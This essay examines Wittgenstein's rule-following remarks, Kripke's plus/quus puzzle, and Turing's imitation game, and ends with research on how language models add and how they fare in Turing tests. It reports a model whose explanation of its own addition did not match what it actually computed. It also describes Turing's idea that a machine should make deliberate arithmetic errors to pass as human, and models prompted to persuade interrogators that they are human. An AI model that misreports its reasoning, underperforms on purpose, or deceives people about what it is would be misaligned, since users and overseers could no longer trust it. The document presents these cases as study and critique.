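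A formula seems to cover every case at once, but the pupil still has to apply it, and people can apply a formula in more than one way (§146). Wittgenstein gives the example of an unfamiliar sign, "*x*!2", which might mean *x*² or 2*x* (§190). Both readings give 4 when *x* is 2, but when *x* is 3 the first gives 9 and the second gives 6. Wittgenstein doesn't object to the ordinary remark that *y* = *x*² determines *y* for a given *x* (§189). It may mean that people with the usual schooling all get the same value, or it may contrast this formula with one such as *y* ≠ *x*², which leaves *y* open. Neither use gives the teacher anything new to show the pupil.

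The teacher may reply that the right step is the one he meant. Wittgenstein asks whether he also meant the pupil to write 1868 after 1866, and 100036 after 100034 (§186). The teacher can truthfully say that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should follow 1000. But this means roughly that he would have said "1002" if anyone had asked, not that he had run through the series in his mind before the pupil started writing. Wittgenstein compares it to saying of a man on a river bank, "If he had fallen in, I should have jumped in after him" (§187).

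Wittgenstein argues that a picture in the mind does not settle how to go on, using the word "cube" as an example (§139). Suppose someone hears the word, has a drawing of a cube before his mind, and then points to a triangular prism. The prism seems not to fit the drawing, but we can easily imagine a method of projection (a way of matching the lines of a drawing to a solid) that makes it fit. Adding the method to the picture, say by drawing two cubes with lines joining them, does not help, since people could apply the larger drawing in different ways too (§141). A picture in the mind is as open to different applications as a drawing on the table.

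An explanation of the order has the same weakness. If the teacher says that "+2" means writing the next number but one, the pupil can reply that he did, because for him the next number but one after 1000 is 1004. If the teacher explains that phrase too, the pupil can take the new explanation in his own way. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets" (§198). An inner voice would not help either, because the pupil would have to know how to obey it, and it could guide him wrong as well as right (§213). Wittgenstein thinks it would be almost more correct to speak of a new decision at every step than of a new intuition (§186).

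This leads to the paradox of §201. If any action can be made to accord with a rule under some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule under another. The words "accord", "conflict" and "rule" would then have no use.

### Custom and agreement

Wittgenstein blames the problem on the search for an interpretation that needs no further interpretation. He says in the same section that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". People show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. He proposes using the word "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another, as the teacher did when he replaced "+2" with "the next number but one".

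A walker who comes to a signpost usually turns the way it points without interpreting anything, because she has learned to react like this. Wittgenstein says that her training explains what caused her to turn, but not what going by a signpost consists in. Going by a signpost also requires a custom, a regular use of signposts (§198). If only one pointed board had ever been put up, a person who walked in the direction of its blunt end would not have made a mistake.

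For the same reason, Wittgenstein holds that there cannot have been just one occasion on which someone followed a rule (§199). He imagines two people from a tribe without games who sit at a board and go through the moves of chess (§200). We would be inclined to say that they were playing. He then supposes that they instead yell and stamp their feet in a way that someone could translate into a correct game of chess. This would fit the rules equally well, but he doubts that we would have any right to call it a game.

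The pupil's confidence does not make him right either, because thinking that one is following a rule is not the same as following it (§202). Commentators disagree about whether this means that someone who had always lived alone could not follow rules. Wittgenstein clearly excludes a rule that someone followed only once, and a standard that nobody else could understand even in principle. But he imagines people who talk only to themselves, whose language an explorer might translate (§243), so he does not seem to think that following a rule requires other people.

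Wittgenstein does require that people mostly agree in what they do. Mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule (§240). When an imagined critic asks whether human agreement then decides what is true and false, Wittgenstein replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is agreement in form of life and not in opinions (§241). He compares this with measuring (§242). If carpenters measuring the same table kept getting different lengths, with nothing to explain the difference, there would be no such thing as measuring it. But their agreement does not make the table 90 centimetres long, and they may all be wrong if the tape has stretched. Similarly, agreement in counting makes it possible for 1002 to be right and 1004 wrong, but people do not establish that 1002 is right by voting on it.

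Lupacchini reports that Wittgenstein told his class in 1939 that the truths of logic rest on a "consensus of *action*", not of opinion. When Wittgenstein compared the results of multiplication with measurements in an archive, Turing asked what happens when he does a multiplication that is not in the archive, since there are infinitely many. Wittgenstein answered that this was like counting to a number nobody had counted to before. He then asked whether a new example needed a new rule, and said, "The fact is that we recognize it."

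Turing's question was fair, since no past agreement covers a product that nobody has worked out. Wittgenstein's answer makes sense if people share a technique and not just a set of results. Two people who multiply the same large numbers in separate rooms usually get the same product, although neither has seen it before. According to *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the ‘Finitude’ of Language*, both men faced the problem of how a finite set of signs can express a procedure that has no end. Turing's finite tables are one way to write such procedures down, and Wittgenstein asked what people must do with the signs for them to express a procedure.

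Wittgenstein had been considering how one might remove a contradiction from a calculus by taking its rules in a new way, and how another contradiction might then arise. Turing remarked that people do not seriously reinterpret rules in practice, and Wittgenstein answered, "We do not imagine a case of *interpreting* a rule!" They meant slightly different things. Turing could set reinterpretation aside because it hardly ever happens, but for Wittgenstein, the fact that people normally act on a rule without interpreting it was the answer to the paradox.

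### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer that fits her earlier use of "plus" is 5, because she used to mean *quus* by that word. *x* quus *y* is the same as *x* + *y* when both numbers are smaller than 57, and is 5 in every other case.

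| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The suggestion is absurd, but Kripke asks what fact about the woman makes it false. Her earlier sums fit both functions. She may say that she learned to add by counting, so she would put 68 marbles and 57 marbles in a heap and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more things in it. Each rule she cites raises the same doubt, as with the pupil.

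She might point instead to her dispositions, since she is disposed to say 125 and not 5. But people are also disposed to forget to carry, and nobody is disposed to answer when the numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. The sceptic also asked what she should say, and her dispositions only help predict what she will say. *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise* (Gandon, 2019) quotes Kripke's objection that the dispositional theory is "simply an equation of performance and correctness".

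Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. His "sceptical solution" instead describes when people may say that somebody means plus. They may say it of someone whose answers agree with theirs often enough, and they will stop saying it of the woman if she regularly answers 5.

Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and John McDowell objected in 1984 that Kripke misreads Wittgenstein. Kripke relied on the first paragraph of §201, which states the paradox. In the next paragraph, Wittgenstein says the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, the assumption that grasping a rule must involve interpreting it. He therefore rejects the paradox and needs no sceptical solution.

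The objection is right about the text, but it may not satisfy the sceptic, who can still ask what it is to grasp a rule without interpreting it. In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, Raleigh contrasts McDowell, who thinks there is little to say in general about why one continuation accords with a meaning, with Crispin Wright, who thinks people's best judgements help constitute the meaning. Raleigh himself stresses that writing 1002 must belong to a wider practice of counting with a recognisable purpose, in which people let others correct them.

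In ordinary life the woman can justify her answer: 8 and 7 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1, and 6, 5 and 1 make 12. Her reasons eventually come to an end, but this is a problem only for someone who thinks every step needs a further reason. Kripke and his critics agree that no picture, formula or feeling in her head settles all her future sums by itself.

### Whether a mechanism settles the next step

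A machine seems to avoid the difficulty. Nobody has to explain an order to a gearwheel, and the machine's later movements seem to be in it from the start, like things in a drawer that we only have to take out (§193).

Wittgenstein traces this impression to a particular use of machines and drawings. An engineer can work out from a drawing of a crank and piston where the piston will be after half a turn, much as one can work out the twenty-fifth number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16. The engineer ignores the possibility that the parts might bend, break off or melt. If the real piston stops short, he looks for a bent rod rather than a mistake in his geometry. He is using the machine as a symbol of a way of moving. People who forget this may credit the real machine with a mysterious certainty that no metal has, though they remember that parts wear out when they have to predict what an actual machine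 will do.

Kripke reads these remarks as a contrast between a program and the physical machine that runs it. Gandon replies that Wittgenstein's examples are pins, sockets and cranks, not computers. He traces the comparison between machines and rules to kinematics, which Wittgenstein knew from his engineering training. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux had made kinematics independent of the rest of mechanics, and he treated the rigidity of machine parts as a rule of the science rather than an experimental finding. Wittgenstein told his 1939 class that kinematics is really a branch of geometry. On Gandon's reading, Wittgenstein did not object to kinematics, where the rules do fix the movements in advance, but only to philosophers who take it as a model for all rules.

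This account explains better where the example came from, but Kripke's contrast still applies to computers. Suppose an adding machine prints 5 for 68 + 57. A wheel may have jammed, or someone may have built the machine to compute quus, with a stop at that point, and it is working correctly. The two machines could be alike in every part, so one has to know what the machine is for to tell a jam from a proper stop.

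Raleigh finds the same argument in Wittgenstein's remarks from the early 1930s on the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper. To explain the meaning of the holes by the notes the mechanism produces, one has to specify that the mechanism is in good condition, because a pianola in bad repair hisses and bangs. That specification relies on the distinction between right and wrong that the mechanism was supposed to explain.

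Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, drew a closely related distinction in reply to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes (pp. 448–449). A machine makes an *error of functioning* when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave otherwise than its designers intended. Turing says philosophers like to ignore such faults, and so they discuss "abstract machines", which are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects" and by definition cannot break down. An *error of conclusion* can arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals". A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working perfectly, but it is making an error of conclusion if people read its output as equations.

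Turing's abstract machine is close to Wittgenstein's machine as symbol, and Turing was equally clear that no real machine is like it. He says that "strictly speaking there are no such machines" as ones that jump from one definite state to another, since everything really moves continuously (p. 439). It is convenient to treat a light switch as either on or off and ignore the positions in between.

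In Turing's terms, the jammed adder makes an error of functioning. The quus machine does not, but it makes an error of conclusion if a shopkeeper reads its output as a sum. It makes no error for someone who wanted quus. Identifying either kind of error requires knowing what the designers intended or what the users take the output to mean, as well as how the parts move. Turing's distinction supports Wittgenstein's view that a mechanism does not provide its own standard of correctness, although Turing did not draw this conclusion about rules in general.

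Turing also distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour" (p. 452). A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the body, such as that a man will squeak if someone pinches him. This is nearly the difference between following a rule and fitting one. To show how hard laws of behaviour may be to find, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number (p. 453). The guesser lacks only information, since he could work out the next reply if he looked up the program. Wittgenstein's problem remains even though the teacher and the pupil both have the whole order in front of them.

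### How language models add

Unlike with an adding machine, nobody wrote a table of instructions for addition into a language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it continues text well, and the model gains some ability to add along the way. If it answers 5 to 68 + 57, its chips are almost certainly working as designed, so the mistake is an error of conclusion. When a model gives the right answer, we can still ask whether it follows the rule of addition or only fits it, and researchers have begun to trace what happens inside.

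Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found parallel paths, one of which estimated the sum at about 92 while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add internally without such help.

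The model also used this part when nobody had asked it to add. The part helped to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped this part for the one that handles a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the part contributes to the answer and that the model had not just memorised the sum. Anthropic cautions, though, that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that its tools may introduce some of the patterns it finds.

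The fact that the model does not carry the 1 does not show that it only fits the rule, because people often add 36 and 59 by taking 1 from 36 + 60, and they are still adding. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and asks whether we should say that they do not calculate (§236). He offers no verdict, only the comment "a family of cases". He was also wary of settling such questions by appeal to a hidden mechanism. In discussing how we tell a pupil who can read from one who is pretending, he says that the supposed mechanisms in their heads are hypotheses to explain what we observe (§156). We call people readers because of what they do with a page, and we did so long before anybody knew anything about their brains.

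The schoolbook explanation is still false if the model offers it as a report of what went on inside. It can nevertheless be a good reason for the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 95 is right. The traced paths are causes of the answer. A person who says "I carried the 1" usually gives both a reason and a true report, at least if she did the sum on paper, so it is easy to overlook that a good reason can be a false report. Anthropic's finding shows that this happens in this model, and that one should not rely on the model's account of its own workings.

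Whether the model uses the rule as a standard depends on other things, such as whether it finds mistakes in other people's sums, withdraws its own answer when the carrying shows it is wrong, and does both reliably with new numbers. Language models now do much of this. Shanker, who held that machines only produce marks that fit the norms of arithmetic, could reply that a correction is just more output that fits. But he would then have to say what a person's corrections have that a model's lack, and after §201 he cannot appeal to an inner interpretation. He could appeal to the role sums play in people's lives, where a cashier who gives the wrong change has to apologise and make up the difference. Tracing a circuit could not show whether sums have any similar role for a model.

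Other studies have found stranger ways of adding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network treats numbers as angles. On a circle of twelve hours, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network combines the angles with trigonometric formulas such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, and does this on several circles at once, each with a different frequency. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, and they propose that these models add in a similar way.

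Later experiments tested whether such patterns produce a model's answers or merely accompany them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained models on modular addition and subtraction in two artificial languages. The models could still solve the problems after losing all the variation in one part of the network except five wave-like components. These components were also necessary for the models' performance. These results do not establish that a model uses the same frequencies, or the same complete circuit, in both languages. The model in *Assign and Add* (2026) seems to use one circuit for modular addition whether a problem contains numerals or letters that stand for them, as one would expect of someone who had learned a rule and not a list.

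Models do not always use the same inner method, however. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch, whether the circular pattern appears depends on how the software splits numbers into units of text. When each number is a single unit, several strategies are possible, and the representation a model develops depends on the procedure that adjusts it during training. Two models may thus get the same sums by different routes, so one cannot define adding by any one of these mechanisms. Both models are right because their answers agree with arithmetic.

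A model might pass millions of tests and still go wrong on some rare kind of sum, which would be a practical counterpart to Kripke's quus. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found such a case in a small model that handles each digit position in a separate stream, and explained it from the model's algorithm. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fully verified a model that adds whole numbers of a given length, including the edge cases, with no known failure modes. For numbers of that length, and as long as the hardware does not fail, knowledge of the mechanism can rule out a quus-like exception, which no list of past answers could do. But the researchers had to supply the rule of addition themselves. If they had wanted a model that computes quus, the same inspection would have shown that nearly all its answers were wrong.

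## What counts as thinking

People can check a machine's sums because they agree on what counts as adding, but they don't agree on what would count as thinking in a machine. Turing dealt with this by replacing the question of whether machines can think with a different one. Wittgenstein looked at how people use the word "think" and asked why the original question puzzles them.

### The imitation game

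Turing begins his 1950 paper by warning against relying on the normal use of "machine" and "think" to answer whether machines can think (p. 433). If common use settled the matter, he argues, the answer would have to come from a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll. He considers this absurd and proposes a game instead.

The first version of Turing's game has only human players. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and may answer a question about his hair by describing a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thinks her best strategy is to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can write the same thing.

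A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before (p. 434). The test therefore compares two error rates. Suppose interrogators pick the wrong player in 30 out of 100 games between a man and a woman. If they also make 30 mistakes in 100 games with the machine, it has done as well as the man, even though the interrogators were right most of the time. Many later experimenters have dropped the game between a man and a woman and ask only whether interrogators do better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

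Readers disagree about whether the machine in Turing's imitation game should pretend to be a woman or a human being of either sex. On p. 434 it takes the man's part and nothing else changes, which suggests that it should pretend to be a woman. But Turing also assumes that its best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would (p. 435), and when he restates the game, the other player is a man (p. 442). An advantage of the first reading is that it gives the man and the machine the same task, since neither is a woman.

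The teleprinter is also meant to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. A machine should not lose because it lacks human skin, just as a man should not be marked down for being slower than an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does (p. 435). Such a machine could fail the imitation game. He called the objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So he meant success to count in a machine's favour, but did not hold that a machine that fails cannot think.

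Turing makes two forecasts on p. 442. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often quote this figure as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personal version of the game, rightly notes that it is part of a prediction, not of the test. The second forecast was about language. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

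### The observer's share

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing held that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we are not tempted to see it as intelligent. One person may therefore find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Floyd calls intelligence, on this view, a "response-dependent" concept. "Funny" is a simpler example, since whether a joke is funny has something to do with whether people laugh.

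The 1948 report also describes an earlier game. A poor chess player sits in one room and plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. Turing said he had tried something like this, and that the player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) interprets human and machine behaviour in this game as comparable because formal rules and search constrain both. This describes chess well, since a player has few ways to show that he is human. In 1950 Turing removed the restriction by letting the interrogator talk about anything.

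The idea about the observer helps explain why the interrogator in Turing's 1950 game cannot see how the players work. Turing thought that people who learn how a machine does something tend to find the method "really rather base", whatever it is, because it must be mechanical (pp. 449–450). People judge one another by what they say and know little about the brain behind it, and the game puts the interrogator in the same position. But the interrogator's ignorance may also work in the machine's favour. Turing did not say how much weight to give to the engineer who knows the machine's rules and is unimpressed.

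In his 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing gave an argument that does not depend on an observer. A digital computer is universal, so it can imitate any other calculating machine if it has enough storage and speed and the right program. If a brain is a machine of that kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that one could reasonably challenge the argument's assumptions, including that calculation can predict a brain's behaviour at all. He said nobody knew how to write the program, but thought that by the end of the century it would probably be extremely hard to guess whether a man or a machine was answering typed questions.

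Turing's last recorded remarks on the subject come from *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing did not want to define thinking and saw no need for them to agree on a definition. If pressed, he said, he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He thought it more important to separate the properties of a brain that they wanted to discuss from those they didn't, such as its having "the consistency of cold porridge". He conceded that whether a machine could pass his test was a different question from whether machines think, but said it seemed close enough for their purpose.

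In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum), Diane Proudfoot points to a more cautious forecast that Turing made in the same broadcast. When Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance. This does not contradict his 1950 forecast, which gave the interrogator five minutes and allowed him to be right up to 70 per cent of the time.

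### Wittgenstein on thinking machines

In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein describes thinking as "the activity of operating with signs" (p. 6). The hand performs this activity when we think by writing, and the mouth and larynx when we think by speaking. He was opposing the idea that thinking always happens separately, in a private inner place, and that writing and speech merely report it. Someone who works out a route by drawing it is thinking as she draws, and need not also draw it in her mind.

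Wittgenstein does not conclude that calculating machines think, although they too operate with signs. He says people ask "Could a machine think?" (p. 16) when they feel that thought must be private, and he compares the question with "Can a machine have toothache?" Someone who says that a machine can't have toothache does not mean that no machine has had one so far. He also denies that the question about thinking is like asking whether a machine could liquefy a gas (p. 47). People might have asked that a century earlier, and engineers later answered it by building such a machine. But the sentence "a machine thinks" seems nonsensical to him, as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

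Livengood and Sytsma's *Empirical Investigations* distinguishes two readings of this passage. On the simpler reading, Wittgenstein holds that whether machines can think is a conceptual question that science cannot settle. On the other, he notices that he is inclined to call the sentence absurd, although he has no trouble with a machine that produces all the outward signs of thinking, and he wants to know why. His wording supports the second reading. He says only that the sentence "seems somehow nonsensical", and he was generally suspicious of what philosophers are inclined to say.

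In §281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that we can say something has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one. In §359 he asks again whether a machine could think, and whether it could be in pain. He then asks whether the human body is such a machine, and answers that it surely comes as close as possible to being one. In §360 he considers the protest that a machine surely can't think. He asks whether that is an empirical statement and says no: we say that something thinks only if it is a human being or resembles one. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and perhaps even of ghosts.

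Wittgenstein still thought this was a question of grammar, but he dropped the comparison with the number 3. Nothing could make a number more like a coloured thing, whereas some things resemble a human being more closely than others do. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, also finds the later remarks more ambivalent, and quotes one from the 1940s in which Wittgenstein calls thinking "a fluid concept" and says that what counts as operating with symbols "must be looked at separately in each individual case".

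Whether the word "like" leaves room for machines is disputed. According to Penco, Gerard Casey read Wittgenstein as arguing that machines do not think because we can say only of human beings and what is sufficiently like them that they think, and machines are not sufficiently like them. Casey objected that this rules out only existing machines. To rule out all machines, Wittgenstein would need the premise that no machine could ever be sufficiently like a human being, and nobody can know that in advance.

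Casey is right that §360 does not exclude machines forever. That does not mean engineers could settle the matter by measuring how closely a machine resembles a human being, since they would first have to know which resemblances count. A shop-window dummy looks far more like a person than a wriggling fly does, yet Wittgenstein remarks in §284 that pain seems able to get a foothold in the fly. In §361 he imagines someone saying that a chair is thinking. He suggests that we want to ask where it is thinking because we want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for instance whether its head is at the top of the back.

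Turing and Wittgenstein come closest to direct disagreement here. Turing decided in advance that only what a player can type is relevant. For Wittgenstein, the relevant likeness is to a living human being, who winces, hesitates, reaches for things and looks away. People use words for thinking and feeling among others who respond to all of this. In §281 he refers to behaviour, and conversation is a large part of human behaviour, so a machine that talks well is like a human being in an important respect. He gives no rule for deciding whether that is enough.

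### Describing usage without counting votes

Turing's and Wittgenstein's positions on whether machines think both look unstable. Turing refused to settle the question by looking at how people use the word "think", but then predicted how that usage would change. Wittgenstein relied entirely on usage, but never proposed polling people about it.

Livengood and Sytsma find it natural to read Turing's remark about a Gallup poll as "a slap at Wittgenstein", whose lectures Turing had attended. If the meaning of a word is its use, a survey of the people who use "think" should show what it means, and Turing thought this absurd. The argument is a weak objection to Wittgenstein, because answering a pollster is only one use of a word, and an odd one. We can learn more about what people mean by "promise" from how they treat someone who breaks one than from asking them whether a dog can promise. A poll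 collects opinions, and in §241 Wittgenstein had distinguished agreement in opinions from agreement in the language people use.

Livengood and Sytsma accept that we learn little from asking people directly, since their answers do not show why they gave them. They recommend experiments that vary the wording, along with studies of reaction times and large collections of text. Unlike Wittgenstein, they hold that describing usage is empirical work, and they seem to be right, since any claim about how people talk may be false. But a competent speaker does not need a survey to know that people do not ask what their chairs are thinking, and most of Wittgenstein's reminders are equally obvious.

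Turing's two statements are consistent if the question had no clear sense in 1950 but might acquire one later. This position is surprising because in 1939 he had resisted Wittgenstein's suggestion that a mathematician who discovers a construction gives the word "analogous" a new meaning. In 1950 he expected the word "think" to change and was content to wait.

Turing's forecast does not separate a change in "the use of words" from a change in "general educated opinion". The word "computer" usually meant a person in 1936 and a machine by the end of the century. It changed because people began to use it for something else, not because they discovered they had been wrong about what computers were. If the use of "think" changed in the same way, Turing's forecast would come true without anyone having changed their mind about machines.

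Livengood and Sytsma also object that Turing's method won't persuade someone who finds the idea of a thinking machine nonsensical. If a machine wins the imitation game, that person will conclude that winning is not enough for thinking. They contrast Turing's method with Wittgenstein's aim, which was to find out what made the question puzzling. Turing's new question can be a good one for engineers without resolving the old puzzle. Turing partly admitted this in 1952, when he said only that the two questions were near enough for the purpose of the discussion.

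### Objections to the game as a criterion

Turing called his test "our criterion for 'thinking'" (p. 436). In *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test* (2014), the philosopher Ondřej Beran draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the test cannot be a criterion for thinking.

Beran's first objection is that we normally use several criteria to apply a word, while the imitation game supplies only one. If passing the game is the sole test of thinking in a machine, nothing distinguishes thinking from passing the game. Beran compares this to a doctorate. Somebody who has passed the examinations and defended a thesis is a doctor, and it makes no sense to ask whether she really is one. But people do ask whether a successful program really thinks, so "thinking" is not a title of that kind. A single criterion also encourages people to try to meet it rather than achieve what it is supposed to indicate.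 Beran's example is a joke from Kingsley Amis's novel *Lucky Jim*: great artists have a lot of women, so a man who can get a lot of women must be a great artist.

This objection applies better to later competitions than to Turing, who allowed that a machine might think and still play badly. The warning about producing the criterion is fair, though, since Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that it would not be identified as a machine (p. 448).

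Beran's second objection is that speech is not a criterion for thinking, even among people. We do not infer that our neighbours think from the fact that they speak well. He cites the *Investigations* (Part II, section iv), where Wittgenstein says that his attitude towards another person is an attitude towards a soul, and that he is not of the *opinion* that the other has one. We treat small children as thinking beings before they can talk, and we don't think that an eloquent professor is more of a thinking being than a quiet farmer. A parrot may produce whole sentences at suitable moments, but we do not credit it with human thoughts.

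Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing, then nobody can be sure that other people think either. Instead of arguing about this continually, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks" (p. 446). Wittgenstein would have agreed that Jefferson's demand can't settle whether machines think. But the phrase "polite convention" suggests that we doubt that other people think and don't say so out of politeness, whereas a mother comforting a crying child has no such doubt and isn't following a convention.

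This difference between the two men is real, and it makes Beran's point stronger than Turing's reply allows. But the imitation game may still be useful. Beran concedes that we use criteria when we are in doubt, and people are in doubt about machines. A test might help them judge something unfamiliar, even though they need none for their neighbours.

Beran's last objection is that no one can change the meaning of "thinking" by decree. He argues that even complete success in the imitation game would not make machines thinkers until people's concept of thinking had shifted, as their concept of flying did after a time when they thought only birds and angels could fly. He allows that this may happen. Turing expected the shift and did not claim to have brought it about, so they hardly disagree on this point.

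Other philosophers deny that Turing was offering a criterion in the strict sense. They reject the common reading of him as a behaviourist, someone who thinks that having a mind is just behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot argues that Turing cannot have meant the test as an operational definition of thinking, because he said in the 1952 broadcast that he did not want to give a definition. On her reading, Turing holds machines to the standard we use for each other, which is ordinary conversation and not an inspection of the brain.

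Proudfoot also answers a well-known counterexample, a machine that stores every possible conversation and looks up its replies. Critics conclude that the test is unsound because such a machine would pass without thinking. Proudfoot points out that Turing and Newman had discussed searches of this kind and said they might take thousands of millions of years. This is a good reply if the test is a practical guide to what thinks, because no such machine will ever be built. It would be a poor defence if the test were a definition, since a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too.

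Floyd goes further and describes the game as a social experiment in "phraseology" (people's ways of putting things) and as a language-game in Wittgenstein's sense. On her account, Turing mainly wanted people to explore together how their talk about themselves changes when they live among computers, not to find out whether machines can fool people. This reading fits his forecast about the use of words and his view that intelligence depends partly on the observer, but it fits the details of the game less well. Turing asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly, and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". He also did not write that playing the game would cause the change in language he predicted.

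Proudfoot and Floyd argue convincingly that Turing did not reduce thinking to behaviour. He wrote that he did not wish to deny that there is a mystery about consciousness (p. 447). But he believed that conversational behaviour was the right thing to look at, and Beran's objections concern that belief, whether or not one calls it behaviourism.

### How machines have done at the game

No machine had met Turing's first forecast by the year 2000. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that some versions of the language model GPT-4 had reached the forecast's threshold by misleading interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time. The test was easier than Turing's, because each interrogator talked to only one partner and could not compare a machine with a person. *Who are you?* described another two-party game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes. They correctly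 identified their partner as a person or a machine in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent when the partner was a machine.

Turing's three-player arrangement is harder for the machine. Proudfoot took part in a strict version of it, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). GPT-4-Turbo failed this test, which set no time limit and also included the game between a man and a woman.

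Jones and Bergen obtained a different result with other models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025). Their participants were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Participants played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 games for analysis. The median game had only eight messages.

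Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background information. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

| Machine | Interrogators took it for the human | Students | Prolific | Interrogators were right |
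|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% | 79% |

By the usual standard, the two models with a persona passed, because interrogators could not reliably pick out the person. Turing's forecast required only that interrogators be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it even without a persona. ELIZA came within three percentage points of meeting it among the Prolific participants, which suggests that Turing's figure is a poor measure of intelligence. He also underestimated the storage needed. LLaMa-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, and even at eight binary digits each they take up more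 than three thousand times the capacity he expected.

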